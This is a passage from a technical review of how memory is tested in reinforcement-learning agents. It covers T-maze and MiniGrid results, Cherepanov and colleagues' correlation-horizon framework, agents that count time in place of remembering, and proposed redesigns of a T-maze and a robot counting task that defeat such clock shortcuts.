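Fading memories could have a similar weakness. Suppose a simplified agent's entire memory is one number, m. The agent adds 1 to m for a left cue and subtracts 1 for a right cue, and m shrinks by a fifth at every step. At the junction, the agent turns left if m is positive and right if it is negative.

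If all corridors have ten steps, the previous cue has faded to 0.8¹⁰, or about 11%, of the strength of the current one. All earlier cues combined add up to at most about 12%, so the current cue always decides the turn. But if the last two corridors were each only two steps long, their cues still have 64% and 41% of the current cue's strength. If both point the other way, they slightly outweigh the current cue and the agent turns the wrong way.

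If m faded faster, halving at every step, the older cues could never outweigh the current one. But after ten steps the current cue would have shrunk to about a thousandth of its original size and would be hard to read. Fixed lengths avoid this conflict because the cues are always well separated.

An LSTM can avoid this problem by setting its forget gate to 0 when a new cue appears, which erases the old cue, and then holding the gate at 1 until the agent reaches the junction. The length of the corridor then makes no difference. This supports the explanation that Shchendrigin and colleagues give for the LSTM agent's success. The real FFM has many traces and a network that processes them, so the limits of this example don't apply to it.

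The transfer tests provide some further evidence, because an agent that has learned a particular lag should cope with more corridors of the same length but fail if the length changes. FFM agents trained on several fixed corridors transferred to longer and shorter chains, and SHM agents to shorter ones. The GRU agent handled changes in corridor length better than either, and the LSTM agent did better still. Shchendrigin and colleagues say FFM can generalise a learned pattern but not adapt it.

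These results fit retrieval at a learned lag, but they don't establish it. Changing the corridor length also changes the positions the agent sees, and the new ones may be unfamiliar. Retrieving the wrong cue also can't explain all of FFM's failure in the uniform chains, since an old cue would still give the correct direction half the time.

The LSTM agent generalized more broadly when it trained on uniform lengths. It succeeded completely on corridors shorter than those it had trained on, whatever the number of corridors in training or testing. After training with a maximum length of 5, it also had partial success at length 10. GTrXL transferred oddly from uniform to fixed lengths. It succeeded only 15% of the time on its training task of three uniform corridors with a maximum length of 5, but then completed five fixed corridors in 38% of episodes. The standard error was 0.21, so this may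 mostly reflect one or two lucky runs.

The LSTM agent may still have had an internal clock, even though it succeeded. In Weiss and colleagues' string experiments, the LSTM was also the better counter. An agent can keep track of time without depending on it to find the current cue. Success with variable lengths rules out only dependence on one particular delay.

### Were uniform lengths simply harder to learn?

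The scores come from agents trained separately in each regime. They measure how well an agent learned with variable delays, not how an agent trained on a fixed delay performs when the delay changes. A low score could therefore mean that the agent's memory is inadequate for the task, or only that training didn't find a solution.

Varying the corridor lengths didn't make the task harder for every agent. With five corridors, the LSTM agent scored 1.00 when lengths varied up to 10 but only 0.69 when all were 10. The variation may have helped, because short corridors reward an agent for holding a cue for just one or two steps. The agents in Stepleton and colleagues' Cued Catch task benefited from a similar chance to learn with short delays first.

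FFM's training seems unreliable when the maximum length is 5. It completed three uniform corridors in 43% of episodes, well above the 13% expected from guessing, with a reported standard error of 0.23. Such a large spread probably means that some runs learned the task and others didn't. In the successful runs, FFM was rewriting its memory in an unpredictable setting, which it supposedly can't do.

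The agents' training settings also differed widely. Each agent had about two million steps of experience, but the LSTM agent updated its policy after every 2,048 steps, so it had almost 1,000 rounds of updates. FFM, SHM and the MLP agent collected 65,536 steps before each round, so they had only about 30. GTrXL had about 120. The LSTM agent also began with a learning rate six times that of FFM. PPO can encourage exploration by adding a bonus for varied actions, and the weight on this bonus was 0.1 for the LSTM agent and 0.001 for FFM and SHM.

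Shchendrigin and colleagues tuned each agent for the Endless T-Maze as a whole and used the same settings in both regimes. This makes it fair to compare one agent's results across regimes, but settings that are good enough for fixed lengths may not be good enough for uniform ones. If an agent needs more exploration to find junctions at unpredictable places, the LSTM agent had a considerable advantage unrelated to its forget gate.

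Comparing recurrent networks gives somewhat better support for gates. Shchendrigin and colleagues replaced the LSTM with a GRU and with a plain recurrent network, which has no gates. The plain network transferred to new settings in only a few cases, the GRU in more, and the LSTM in the most. But these tests used fixed lengths, so they don't show that an agent needs gates when the delay varies.

The LSTM agent did worse than some other agents on Color-Cubes, a second task in the same study, in which the agent has to find a cube of a given colour on a grid after the colours have been hidden. In the easiest version, which has one cube and requires no rewriting, the LSTM agent succeeded 52% of the time, compared with 100% for FFM, SHM and GTrXL. Every agent scored zero in the two harder versions, where other cubes randomly moved to new places.

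### How variable delays change the activity of a network

Research on working memory also suggests that a fixed delay can lead to retrieval at a learned lag. Neuroscientists distinguish two ways a network might hold a cue during a delay. In persistent activity, each cue puts the network into a different steady state. In sequential activity, units become active one after another, as time cells do, and the cue determines the sequence.

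A sequence of activity is enough when the delay is fixed, because the decision always comes at the same point in the sequence. The output layer only has to learn what the activity for each cue looks like at that point. If the delay varies, the output layer has to recognise the cue from the activity at many different points. A steady state makes this much easier, because the activity for each cue can be read the same way at any time.

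In *A diverse range of factors affect the nature of neural representations underlying short-term memory*, Orhan and Ma (2019) trained recurrent networks on several short-term memory tasks under a wide range of conditions. They found that the networks' activity ranged from persistent to sequential, and that variable delays made it more persistent. These were small networks trained on working-memory tasks, not agents exploring a maze, so the result makes it plausible that FFM or SHM had a learned lag but doesn't show that either did.

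Waiting may be as much of an obstacle as remembering. *Dynamical phases of short-term memory mechanisms in RNNs* (2025) reports on more than 35,000 recurrent networks trained to tell cues apart and respond after a delay. The networks had little or no trouble learning a version of the task that didn't require a delayed output, which suggests that learning to hold back a response is itself hard. This fits the results from the uniform chains, where the weaker agents seemed to have trouble with when to turn as well as which way.

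Small changes to a task can also affect which mechanism a network learns. In *Dynamical phases of short-term memory mechanisms in RNNs*, adding a period after the response led networks to learn a qualitatively different mechanism. Sequences of activity appeared as a precursor to the networks' solutions. The study also discusses limit cycles, in which activity runs around a repeating loop, as another way to maintain a memory. Such a loop could also serve as a clock, because the network's position on it changes regularly with time.

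A shift towards persistent activity doesn't necessarily remove information about time. The agents in the simulated rodent test still had a readable time code after training with variable delays, even though they could no longer use it to predict when the delay would end.

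## Why can short-term memory look sufficient?

Varying the delay stops an agent from relying on one fixed schedule, but it can make a memory task easier if some of the delays are short. An agent that can look back only a few steps will pass the episodes with short delays, and its average score may make its memory seem much longer than it is. Cherepanov and colleagues observed this with a reinforcement-learning agent, and they give a procedure for working out in advance which kind of memory a task tests.

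### How far back a decision reaches

The procedure compares the agent's context length, K, with a property of the task. K is the number of recent steps available to the agent, where each step consists of an observation, an action and a reward. A feedforward network that receives only the current step has K = 1. For a transformer, K is the number of steps its attention covers.

The task's correlation horizon, ξ, is the number of steps over which a decision reaches back to the event it depends on. If the event starts at step t_e and ends at step t_e + Δt, and the agent has to use it at step t_r, then

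ξ = t_r − t_e − Δt + 1.

ξ is the number of steps from the last step of the event to the decision, including both, so it is slightly larger than the delay. If a cue is visible only at step 0 and the agent has to turn at step 10, then Δt = 0 and ξ = 11. An agent with a window of K = 11 steps still has the cue in its window when it turns, but with K = 10 it has just lost it.

Cherepanov and colleagues say an agent uses short-term memory to recall an event if ξ ≤ K, and long-term memory if ξ > K. They complain that many researchers call a few steps short-term and hundreds of steps long-term, regardless of the agent. By their definition, 500 steps is short-term for a transformer with K = 1,000.

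A task can have many horizons, because it contains several events or because the corridor length varies. The shortest one determines the border:

border = min ξ − 1.

If K is at or below the border, every relevant event has left the window by the time the agent needs it, so only long-term memory can help. If K is at least the longest horizon, short-term memory is always enough. In between, some decisions need long-term memory and others don't, and an average score combines both kinds of decision.

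### The procedure on a T-maze

Cherepanov and colleagues work through a T-maze with a corridor of length L, where an episode lasts T = L + 1 steps. They start by listing every pair of an event and a decision that depends on it. Here there is just one, the cue and the turn. (A task with no such pairs can't test memory at all.)

Next, they calculate the horizon ξ for each pair. The cue appears at step 0 and the turn comes at step T − 1, so ξ = T and the border is T − 1. For a ten-step corridor, ξ is 11 and the border is 10.

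The experimenter then chooses K, the length of the agent's window. The experiment tests short-term memory if K is 11 steps or more, and long-term memory if K is 10 or fewer, provided the agent has a mechanism that could carry information beyond the window. Cherepanov and colleagues advise setting K well below this border, which makes the mechanism's contribution easier to see.

The experimenters tested this on DTQN and DQN-GPT-2, two agents that combine a transformer with Q-learning, which estimates the value of each action. With a window of K = 15 and a maze of length ξ = 15, both earned the full return of 1.0. Cutting K to 5 lowered the return to 0.5, which is what guessing would earn. Shortening the maze to ξ = 5 as well restored it to 1.0. Neither agent showed any long-term memory, but testing them only with a window as long as the maze would have given perfect scores.

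This T-maze also rules out a strategy described earlier, in which an agent stores the cue in its arrival time by waiting after one cue and not the other. The episode lasts only long enough to walk to the junction and turn, so an agent that wastes a single step loses its reward.

### When some corridors are short

MiniGrid-Memory is a similar task on a grid. As described on the Farama Foundation's *Memory* page, the agent sees an object in a small room, then walks down a narrow hallway that splits in two. Each branch ends in an object, and the agent has to go to the one that matches the first. In Cherepanov and colleagues' version, the agent starts at a random position in the corridor and must first find the room. It sees only 3 × 3 cells at a time and has 95 steps.

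Cherepanov and colleagues tested SAC-GPT-2, a transformer trained with another reinforcement-learning algorithm, soft actor-critic. It has no memory beyond its window. They used a map of size 21 and compared two kinds of corridor. In the fixed mode ξ was always 22, and in the variable mode it ranged from 7 to 22. They trained the agent three times in each condition.

With K = 22, the agent succeeded in both modes. With K = 14, it failed when the corridors were fixed but succeeded almost every time when they varied. An experimenter who used only variable corridors, and saw that 14 was less than the map size of 21, would have concluded that the agent had long-term memory. But the border in the variable mode is 7 − 1 = 6, so K = 14 falls in the range where the two kinds of memory are mixed.

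Suppose all sixteen horizons from 7 to 22 are equally likely. An agent with K = 14 still has the cue in its window in the short corridors, those with horizons from 7 to 14, so it solves half of the episodes. It guesses in the other half and gets half of those right, for a total of 75%. A reader could easily mistake that score for evidence of a slightly unreliable long-term memory.

But the reported success rate was close to 100%, well above 75%. If p is the share of episodes in which the cue is still in the window, an agent that guesses in the others succeeds in (1 + p)/2 of all episodes. To reach 95%, it would need the cue to be in the window in 90% of episodes.

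Shorter corridors may have been more common than longer ones. Cherepanov and colleagues give the range of lengths but not how often each occurred. *Sparsely Changing Latent States for Prediction and Planning in Partially Observable Domains* (2021), which uses a 13 × 13 version, describes the corridor length only as randomly generated. The Farama Foundation lists "Random" versions without giving a distribution.

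The stated horizons may also be too long. The formula ξ = L + 1 comes from the T-maze, where L is the length of the corridor. In MiniGrid-Memory, L is the size of the map, which also includes the starting room. If every horizon were three steps shorter, K = 14 would cover eleven of the sixteen, and the expected success rate would be 84%. The fixed corridor would still be too long for the window, so the result there wouldn't change.

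The agent may also have passed the cue along through its own behaviour, since its window contains its recent actions as well as its observations. After seeing a key, it could make an unnecessary turn and repeat it every ten steps or so, which would keep some trace of the key in the window. The 95-step limit leaves plenty of time for the extra turns, and short corridors might help an agent learn the habit. There is no evidence that SAC-GPT-2 did this, but a breakdown of its success rate by corridor length would help to test the idea, because the success rate of an agent that relied on its window alone should drop to about 50% once ξ exceeds 14.

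The fixed-mode result is therefore easier to interpret than the variable-mode result. It shows that the agent didn't learn to use a cue from outside its window. In variable mode, the average score can hide this limitation, though short corridors may not fully explain why the score was so high.

### Long mazes are also harder to learn

An agent may fail on a long fixed delay because of its training, even if its design is capable of long-term memory. *Recurrent Action Transformer with Memory*, by some of the same researchers, includes a comparison of two agents that learn a T-maze from recorded episodes instead of by trial and error. The Decision Transformer predicts the next action from recent steps and a target return, while BC-LSTM is an LSTM trained by imitation. The researchers trained each agent on mazes of different lengths, then tested it on both shorter and longer ones.

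The Decision Transformer could learn from long mazes, but failed when the test maze was longer than those in training. In one set of results, it succeeded every time at 90 steps and half the time at 480 and 900 steps. This is the expected pattern for short-term memory. In Cherepanov and colleagues' settings for this agent, its window is exactly long enough for the training maze, so the cue falls outside it in any longer maze.

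BC-LSTM had almost the opposite problem. It generalised well when trained on mazes of up to 150 steps, but its success declined with longer training mazes, falling to about half the time at 600 steps or more. The researchers suggest that error signals faded on their way back to the cue, or that the network's capacity was too small. The first explanation seems more likely, since the cue is only one bit and the same kind of network could store it after training on shorter mazes.

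An agent with no long-term memory and an LSTM trained on overly long mazes can both end up at 50%. Testing the LSTM only after training on 600-step mazes would have missed an ability it readily learned from shorter ones.

An average can also hide a failure that isn't caused by the delay. In ViZDoom-Two-Colors, a 3D game, the agent sees a red or green pillar that later disappears, and has to collect objects of the same colour. The Decision Transformer earned 42.3 after green pillars and 7.2 after red ones, so it seems mostly to have collected green objects whichever pillar it had seen. Its average of 24.8 could be mistaken for a sign of mediocre memory. RATE, the paper's own agent, which adds a memory that carries over between segments of the episode, earned 44.7 after green pillars and 38.2 after red ones.

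### Varying the delay above the window

Given these experiments, the designer of a memory task has to choose between the drawbacks of variable and fixed delays. A variable delay stops an agent from counting steps to the decision, and from retrieving a cue at one learned lag, as some agents may have done in the Endless T-Maze. But if the range includes short delays, an agent with only short-term memory can appear to have long-term memory. A fixed delay longer than the window prevents that but makes the schedule predictable.

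Under these definitions, the border depends only on the shortest horizon, so a possible solution is to vary the delay while keeping every value of ξ above K. For an agent with K = 14, the horizon could range from 15 to 30. The table shows the expected results for an agent that has only its window and guesses once the cue has left that window, if all horizons in the range are equally likely.

| Horizon ξ | Expected success with K = 14 | Does the step number give the exact moment to turn? |
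|---|---|---|
| always 22 | 50% | yes |
| 7 to 22 | 75% | no |
| 15 to 30 | 50% | no |

This design is an inference from the definitions. Cherepanov and colleagues don't propose or test it, and their MiniGrid experiment can't confirm it, because the corridors in its variable mode varied and some were also much shorter than in the other mode. Running the agent with horizons from 15 to 30 would show which difference caused the high score.

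In practice, a larger margin would be sensible, as would measuring the horizon in actual episodes, from the last step at which the agent can see the cue. The standard MiniGrid-Memory view is 7 × 7 cells, so an agent might still see the object after it starts down the hallway, which would make its horizon shorter than an estimate from the floor plan. A tight time limit is also important, because with sixteen spare steps the agent could store the cue in its arrival time.

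The main disadvantage is that the agent never gets an easy episode. Shorter delays made learning much easier for BC-LSTM, as they did for the agents in the Cued Catch task. One compromise is to include short delays in training but test only on delays above K. An agent whose only memory is a window would still fail the test, but a failure would be harder to interpret because the cause might be an unfamiliar corridor length rather than poor memory.

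### Recurrent networks and a context length of one

Cherepanov and colleagues assign K = 1 to every recurrent network because it takes in one step at a time. An LSTM that uses a cue from the previous step (ξ = 2) therefore counts as having long-term memory, while a transformer that retrieves a cue from 900 steps ago counts as having only short-term memory if its window covers 1,000 steps.

They accept that the terms are relative to the agent. That is reasonable if the purpose is to find out whether the agent relies on its window or on information carried beyond it. But it makes "long-term memory" a poor basis for ranking agents with different designs. To compare an LSTM with a transformer, one would at least want every horizon to exceed the transformer's window, and to report the number of steps alongside the label.

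The robot policies that Zhang and An tested don't fit the definition easily either. FrameSamp-Modul spreads its 32 frames over the whole episode, so at step 320 neither 32 nor 320 quite describes its context length.

The procedure also uses an "effective context", the number of steps an agent can handle with the help of its memory mechanism. A proper test of long-term memory is supposed to stay within this number, but for many agents it isn't known before the experiment. RATE, with five segments of 30 steps, has a nominal effective context of 150, yet it succeeded in 90% of mazes with 900 steps. Without the component that filters updates to its memory, it succeeded in 61%.

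A recurrent network can also pass what looks like a test of long-term memory by keeping track of time. In *Memory or a Clock?*, Reveron-Fonseca (2026) trained reinforcement-learning agents to pick up a red ball on a 7 × 7 grid that also contained a green key. The agents saw only 5 × 5 cells in front of them, so the ball was often out of sight. Episodes ended after 32 steps, and the reward for success shrank with time.

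On 64 new maps, an LSTM agent succeeded in 95.0% of episodes. A second LSTM agent, whose state was erased at every step during both training and testing, succeeded in 67.0%. Most of this 28-point gap closed when Reveron-Fonseca retrained the second agent, still erasing its state but giving it the step number, and it reached 91.5%. A feedforward network of about the same size reached 91.7% with the step number and 65.1% without it. Without these tests, the gap would look like the contribution of long-term memory, since both LSTM agents have K = 1.

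An agent that received its last four observations and the step number succeeded in 74.2% of episodes, a lower rate than the feedforward network that received the step number and only the current observation. The extra observations can't reduce the best achievable score, so they might have made learning harder.

This is unusually direct evidence from reinforcement learning that a clock can account for most of an apparent memory advantage. However, it comes from one task, one algorithm and small networks. Reveron-Fonseca also added the test of the erased agent with a clock after seeing the main result. The study compares separately trained agents, so it doesn't show what the trained LSTM relied on. A linear decoder could recover the step number quite accurately from the LSTM's state, but this doesn't show that the LSTM used that information.

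The clock wasn't necessarily a shortcut in this task, because the time limit and shrinking reward made the value of a situation depend on the time. Reveron-Fonseca suggests that the step number mainly helped the training algorithm estimate that value, but didn't test a reward that ignores time. The agents could also have used the step number to search in one direction early in the episode and another later.

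### Which event does a decision depend on?

The procedure begins with a list of events and decisions, so it works best when the designer knows exactly what the agent must remember. In the ball-finding task, no single event serves as the cue. A glimpse of the ball may matter in one episode, while the corners the agent has already searched may matter more in another.

Counting tasks are difficult for a different reason. In PickXtimes, the decision to press the button depends on several placements. The last may have happened a few steps ago and the first several hundred steps ago. A policy that uses elapsed time doesn't depend on any of the placements, so the horizons on the designer's list don't describe what it does.

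Long events cause a further problem, because ξ is measured from the end of the event. In BlinkCount, where a robot has to count the blinks of a light, suppose the blinking lasts from step 0 to step 39 and the robot has to start pressing at step 40. Then

ξ = 40 − 0 − 39 + 1 = 2.

By the definition, an agent with K = 2 needs only short-term memory here. But a two-step window is too short to count the blinks, which requires a 41-step window or some way of keeping a running count. For events like this, it would be safer to measure from both the start and the end of the event. The end determines whether the window is too short to contain any of the event, and the start determines whether it can contain all of it.

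## How can a task be designed so that counting time fails?

In a memory task, an agent can use a clock to decide when to act, to substitute for a quantity that grows with time, or to read back a cue that it stored in its own timing. No single change to the task prevents all three, and some changes make the task harder to learn for reasons unrelated to memory. A designer therefore has to combine changes that suit the task.

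### Randomising the delay

A random delay stops an agent from acting at a memorised step. If the agent could also store the cue in its arrival time, the range of delays must be wide compared with the longest time it can wait. With d spare steps and R equally likely corridor lengths, the best accuracy it can reach this way is 50% plus d/(2R). Keeping accuracy to 55% requires R to be ten times d, so a task with five spare steps needs 50 possible corridor lengths.

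The T-mazes in *Explain My Surprise* vary in length much less than this, because the variation has another purpose. Even at a nominal length of 1,000, the range is only ten steps. An agent that could waste ten steps after one of the two cues could always tell them apart by counting time. The agent can't do this in that maze because it can only move forward, and it doesn't need to count to find the junction because a signal marks it. In a maze with free movement, a ten-step variation would give no protection.

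Another maze in *Explain My Surprise* is a better example. Its corridor has up to 20 decision points, all at least 50 steps after the cue. Their places are random, so the agent can't count steps to know when to use the cue, and it must remember the cue for at least 50 steps. The observation marks each point with its own value, but the reward depends on the cue at only one point and is random at the others. The random rewards were meant to distract the training method, and with 19 distracting points and only one predicted event per update, no run learned the task within 45,000 updates. A designer who only wants to prevent counting could leave out the random rewards.

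Randomising the moment of recall can also make the task easier or harder. *Explain My Surprise* includes two supervised tasks that show this. In Copy, a network reads ten digits and reproduces them at the end of the sequence, while in Scattered Copy it reproduces them at random places along the way. On sequences of 520 elements, an LSTM got 12.4% of the digits right in Copy, which is no better than chance, and 80.1% in Scattered Copy. Another recurrent network, SRNN, fell from 100% to 74.5%. The LSTM probably did better because some of the random places came soon after the digits. A change in score after randomising the delay is therefore, on its own, poor evidence about whether a network was counting time.

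### Separating time from quantity

In a counting task, the designer has to stop elapsed time from predicting the count. Varying the pace is the natural way to do this, but modest variation does very little. Suppose each repetition takes 140 steps on average, and the robot should press a button after the third. If the durations vary independently with a standard deviation of 10%, about what Zhang and An measured in PickXtimes, a policy that presses at the first placement after a well-chosen step is right almost every time. Tripling the standard deviation to 30% still leaves it right in about 71% of episodes, because fast and slow repetitions partly cancel out. (These figures assume roughly normal durations.)

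Giving each episode its own pace avoids the cancelling, but the agent may be able to see the pace if its camera shows the arm. It works better to add intervals at random that last as long as a repetition but achieve nothing. These should include movement as well as stillness. As Zhang and An point out, a memory that stores only changes in the image filters out a motionless robot, but a robot can also move without changing anything that matters.

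CountRecall, the card-counting task from POPGym, needs a different change. In the version that Wang and colleagues used, the 104 cards arrive one per step, but the environment could vary the mix by choosing new shares for the four categories in each episode. If every split were equally likely, the best guess of an agent that knew only the step number would be right about 5% of the time halfway through the deck, down from about 18% with equal shares. Removing the timer would help less, because a recurrent agent could still track time by counting every card, whatever its category.

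When a cue represents a number, it should last equally long for every number. Zhang and An recommend fixed-duration cues as an easy addition to any memory benchmark. In BlinkCount, where a light blinks between one and five times, the blinks could occur within a 50-step window in every episode. They would also need random positions within the window. If they were evenly spaced, the gap between the first two would reveal the number, and if they always began at the start of the window, the time of the last one would. Varying the length of each blink would also help, since the total time the light is on otherwise rises with the number of blinks.

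A fixed schedule is harmless if the agent has to remember something other than a number. In Sequence Recall, by Stepleton and colleagues, the agent watches four flashes, each from one of four lights, and must then visit the lights in the same order. Each flash lasts 60 steps, with gaps of 30. An agent could use a clock to label the flashes as first, second, third and fourth, but it would still need 8 bits of memory to store which light each flash came from.

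### Timers, positions and signals

If a task isn't about timing, the simplest approach is to leave timers out of the observation. Positions should be checked too, because an agent that sees how many cells it has walked and counts its steps can tell whether it waited. If it reaches cell 17 at step 17, it never waited, and if it gets there at step 18, it waited once. This works however widely the corridor lengths vary, so randomising the delay may not help if the agent can see its position.

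Other observations can leak the cue itself. In ViZDoom-Two-Colors, where a column shows which colour of object the agent should collect, *Explain My Surprise* leaves the agent's health and past rewards out of its observations. Either would reveal the correct colour, because the agent could pick up one object and see whether it helped.

When episodes end at a time limit, an agent without a timer can't tell how much reward it could still get. A compromise would be to give the step number only to the part of the training algorithm that estimates future reward, not to the policy. But if the two share a network, information about time may still reach the policy. Where duration is part of the task, Zhang and An suggest giving time to the policy as a separate input while the memory continues to follow events. The experimenter can then change the clock without disturbing the memory.

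The opposite approach is to signal the decision point to the agent. With a flag at the junction, counting time doesn't help the agent know when to turn, and a failure is easier to interpret. The passive T-maze that Wang and colleagues use has such a flag. It also allows only L + 1 decisions in a corridor of length L, just enough to walk to the end and turn, so an agent that waits even once never gets to choose a direction. However, a task with a flag no longer tests whether the agent can recognise the right moment by itself.

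A hard limit of this kind is safer than a penalty for each wasted step. Malegaonkar, Patil and Christensen (2026), in *Reward Structure Shapes the Interaction Between Episodic Exploration and Neural Memory*, tested small penalties in two grid tasks. In one of them, MysteryPath, the agent must find an invisible path, and each step off the path sends it back to the start. A penalty of 1/128 for each step off the path left the best strategy unchanged. But without an exploration bonus, every type of agent avoided the penalty by staying on cells it knew to be safe, and never reached the goal in 20 million steps.

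In MiniGrid-Memory, where the agent must remember a cue while moving down a hallway, a penalty on actions caused no such collapse. It wouldn't have prevented waiting either, because the "done" action carried no penalty and an agent could have repeated it indefinitely.

### Choosing and showing the cue

The environment should draw the cue independently of the delay, the starting position and everything else on a schedule. The cues should also be equally common, because an agent that ignores the cue can always pick the more frequent answer. Wang and colleagues trained a version of their agent that erased its summary of the past every 32 steps. In a 128-cell maze it turned the same way in every episode and scored 51.4%. If 70% of the cues had pointed that way, it would have scored 70%. Reporting success separately for each cue makes it easy to see when an agent always gives the same answer.

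Counting time can fail even on a completely fixed schedule if the correct answers are independent of the time step. Malegaonkar and colleagues use TinyReproduce, a modified version of POPGym's Autoencode, in which the agent sees ten symbols one at a time and then has to reproduce them in reverse order. An episode lasts 19 steps unless a wrong symbol ends it early, and the observation shows whether the agent should be watching or answering. Each symbol is one of four, so an agent with a perfect clock and no memory would guess the whole sequence correctly about once in a million attempts. The agents with an LSTM or GRU succeeded about 90% of the time, and the memoryless agent never did.

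The agent must also see the cue. Malegaonkar and colleagues ran MiniGrid-Memory with a view of only 3 × 3 cells, so the agent had to search for the cue. Agents with a GRU or LSTM succeeded in 50% of episodes, which is chance. With a bonus for exploring, the same networks reached 92% and 98%, so the low scores weren't evidence that they couldn't remember. A narrow view keeps the agent from seeing the cue as it moves down the hallway, but it can turn a memory test into a test of exploration. Showing the cue while the agent can't move or look away avoids this problem.

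### Keeping the answer out of the environment

An agent that has seen the cue can sometimes use its surroundings to keep track of the answer instead of remembering it. Stepleton and colleagues wrote their own simple grid games because, in their experience, elaborate 3D games gave agents too many chances to do this, for example by keeping to one side of a corridor.

Their T-maze starts in a room with the cue. After 50 steps, part of the room becomes a teleporter, which takes the agent to limbo, where it can't move for 280 steps. The agent then appears at the exact centre of a corridor with a goal at either end. Every agent starts this final stretch from the same place, so it can't use its earlier position to decide which way to go.

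Holding the agent still also prevents it from keeping time through a routine of movements, as Deverett and colleagues' feedforward agent did. Their agents couldn't learn to hold their gaze still, but in limbo the environment enforces stillness, so the agent doesn't have to learn it. Limbo doesn't vary the delay, though, so an agent could still encode the cue in when it enters limbo. An automatic teleporter would prevent this.

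Removing an object from view is a weaker measure. *Explain My Surprise* uses a version of ViZDoom-Two-Colors that removes the coloured column after 45 steps, so that a memoryless agent can't just keep it in sight. But the agent can move freely while the column is visible, so it could finish those 45 steps beside an object of the right colour. Moving the agent to a random place when the column disappears would prevent that.

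An agent that cannot move could still preserve the cue without memory if it receives its own previous action as an input, as the agents in *Explain My Surprise* and those of Wang and colleagues do. In a holding cell, it could keep choosing "left" after one cue and "right" after the other. The choice would not affect the environment, but the agent would see it at the next step and could repeat it indefinitely, so even a feedforward network could preserve the cue. None of these papers reports an agent doing this, and the designer can rule it out by recording every action in the cell as "none".

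### Adding randomness to the environment

The best-known precedent comes from the Arcade Learning Environment, a standard collection of Atari games for reinforcement learning. It was originally deterministic, so the same actions always led to the same result, and an agent could score well by replaying a memorised sequence of actions without looking at the screen. *Revisiting the Arcade Learning Environment* (Machado, Bellemare and colleagues, 2018) recommended "sticky actions" as a remedy. At each step, the game has a one in four chance of repeating the agent's previous action instead of carrying out the new one. A memorised sequence soon goes wrong, so the agent has to react to what it sees.

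Sticky actions would do little in a T-maze. An agent walking down a corridor chooses "forward" every time, so repeating its last action changes nothing. To vary the walking time, the environment would have to make some steps fail. If each forward step has a one in four chance of failing, a ten-cell corridor takes 13.3 steps on average, with a standard deviation of only 2.1. An agent that waited ten steps after a red cue could still tell the two cues apart from the elapsed time more than 99% of the time.

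A longer corridor doesn't help much, because the random failures average out. Crossing 100 cells takes 133 steps on average, with a standard deviation of 6.7. One large random draw per episode, such as a holding period of 100 to 299 steps, makes the timing much less predictable than many small draws do. Small random failures are still useful against an agent that replays a fixed sequence of movements, which was the problem in Atari.

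### What current benchmarks leave open

The table applies these points to individual tasks, and other tasks in the same benchmarks may differ. The entries for PickXtimes (RoboMME) and BlinkCount (MIKASA-Robo) rely on Zhang and An's measurements of the demonstrations.

| Task | Delay, pace or cue duration | Visible timer or signal | What a clock could supply |
|---|---|---|---|
| T-maze, Stepleton and colleagues | fixed delay of 280 steps in limbo | none | the cue, if the agent times its entry |
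| T-maze, *Explain My Surprise* | varies by ten steps | junction flag | nothing useful |
| Passive T-maze, Wang and colleagues | eight lengths from 32 to 256 in training, 128 in the main test | junction flag | nothing useful |
| Endless T-Maze, Shchendrigin and colleagues | fixed or variable | position in the corridor | when to turn, if lengths are fixed |
| Memory length, bsuite | fixed in each experiment | timer | when to answer |
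| MiniGrid-Memory, Malegaonkar and colleagues | corridor variation not specified | none | the cue, if the agent waits |
| CountRecall, Wang and colleagues | one card per step | timer | an approximate count |
| TinyReproduce, Malegaonkar and colleagues | fixed | watch and answer signals | nothing useful |
| PickXtimes | steady pace | none in the image, but time stamps in some policies' memories | the number of repetitions |
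| BlinkCount | longer cue for more blinks | none in the image, but time stamps in the tested policy's memory | the number of blinks |

Fixed schedules are common, but they are a serious problem mainly in the three counting tasks, where the agent can infer the answer from elapsed time. In most of the T-mazes, the agent can at best use elapsed time to decide when to act.

MiniGrid-Memory leaves room for this shortcut. The version that Malegaonkar and colleagues used is 13 cells wide and allows 845 steps, so an agent could waste hundreds of them. MiniGrid's own reward falls as the episode goes on, but waiting ten steps lowers it by only about 0.01 out of 1. The memoryless agent never averaged above 50% with any view or reward, so it evidently found no way to store the cue in its position. It also had no timer, so the result doesn't show what a time-only policy could do. Cutting the limit to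 the number of steps a direct route needs would largely remove the risk.

### A redesigned T-maze

In a T-maze with a ten-cell corridor, a cue at the first step, a visible timer and no time limit, an agent that can wait could pass by reading the timer instead of remembering the cue. The proposed redesign below combines the measures that prevent this, but nobody has tested these exact settings.

| Feature | Original | Redesign |
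|---|---|---|
| Cue | red or green for one step | red or green with equal probability, for 5 steps, while the agent can't move |
| Delay | ten-cell corridor | holding cell, 100 to 299 steps, all equally likely |
| Actions during the delay | free movement | no effect, and recorded as "none" |
| Release | the agent walks to the junction | automatic, at the centre of the junction |
| Visible information | cue, junction and timer | cue and junction only |
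| Decision | no limit | one step, left or right |
| Reward | +1 if correct, −0.01 per step | +1 if correct, otherwise 0 |
| Test | random episodes | 400 episodes, 200 with each cue |

A time-only policy can't beat 50% here, and neither can an agent whose only memory is a window of 100 steps or fewer, because the shortest delay is 100 steps and the window must also include the decision step. Random guessing will usually score between 45% and 55% over 400 episodes, so a score of 60% would be clear evidence that the agent had retained some information about the cue.

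Because the junction is visible and the agent can't move, the agent couldn't work out the direction by counting time, even if the delay were fixed. Varying the delay is meant to stop the agent from learning to read its memory only after a particular number of steps.

The main risk is that agents won't learn the task at all. Stepleton and colleagues' LSTM agent did well after 140 steps in limbo but not after 280, and the redesign's range of delays includes both. One could train agents with delays from 1 to 299 steps and use the longer range only for testing. The redesign also drops navigation, so it doesn't test whether an agent can remember a cue while doing something else.

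### A redesigned counting task

PickXtimes can keep its basic form, in which the instruction gives a number and the robot presses a button after that many placements. The redesign divides the episode into slots of about 140 steps, the length of one repetition, and a coin toss decides whether a green or yellow light comes on in each slot. If the light is green, the robot picks up the cube and places it on the target. If it is yellow, the robot reaches towards an empty marker 15 cm from the cube, closes its gripper on nothing and returns. This decoy takes the same time as a real repetition and involves a similar amount of movement.

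The required number is 2, 3, 4 or 5, with equal probability. It is never 1, because an episode with a required number of 1 would need no memory. Demonstrations and test episodes both include decoys.

A time-only policy can detect when the robot has just placed the cube and calculate how many slots have passed, but not how many of them were real. Its best strategy is to wait for a certain number of slots and press after the next placement. If the instruction specifies three placements, this works when exactly two of the earlier slots were real, which has a probability of 37.5% with three or four earlier slots.

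| Required placements | Best time-only success, original with a steady pace | Best time-only success, redesign |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | about 100% | 50% |
| 3 | about 100% | 37.5% |
| 4 | about 100% | 31% |
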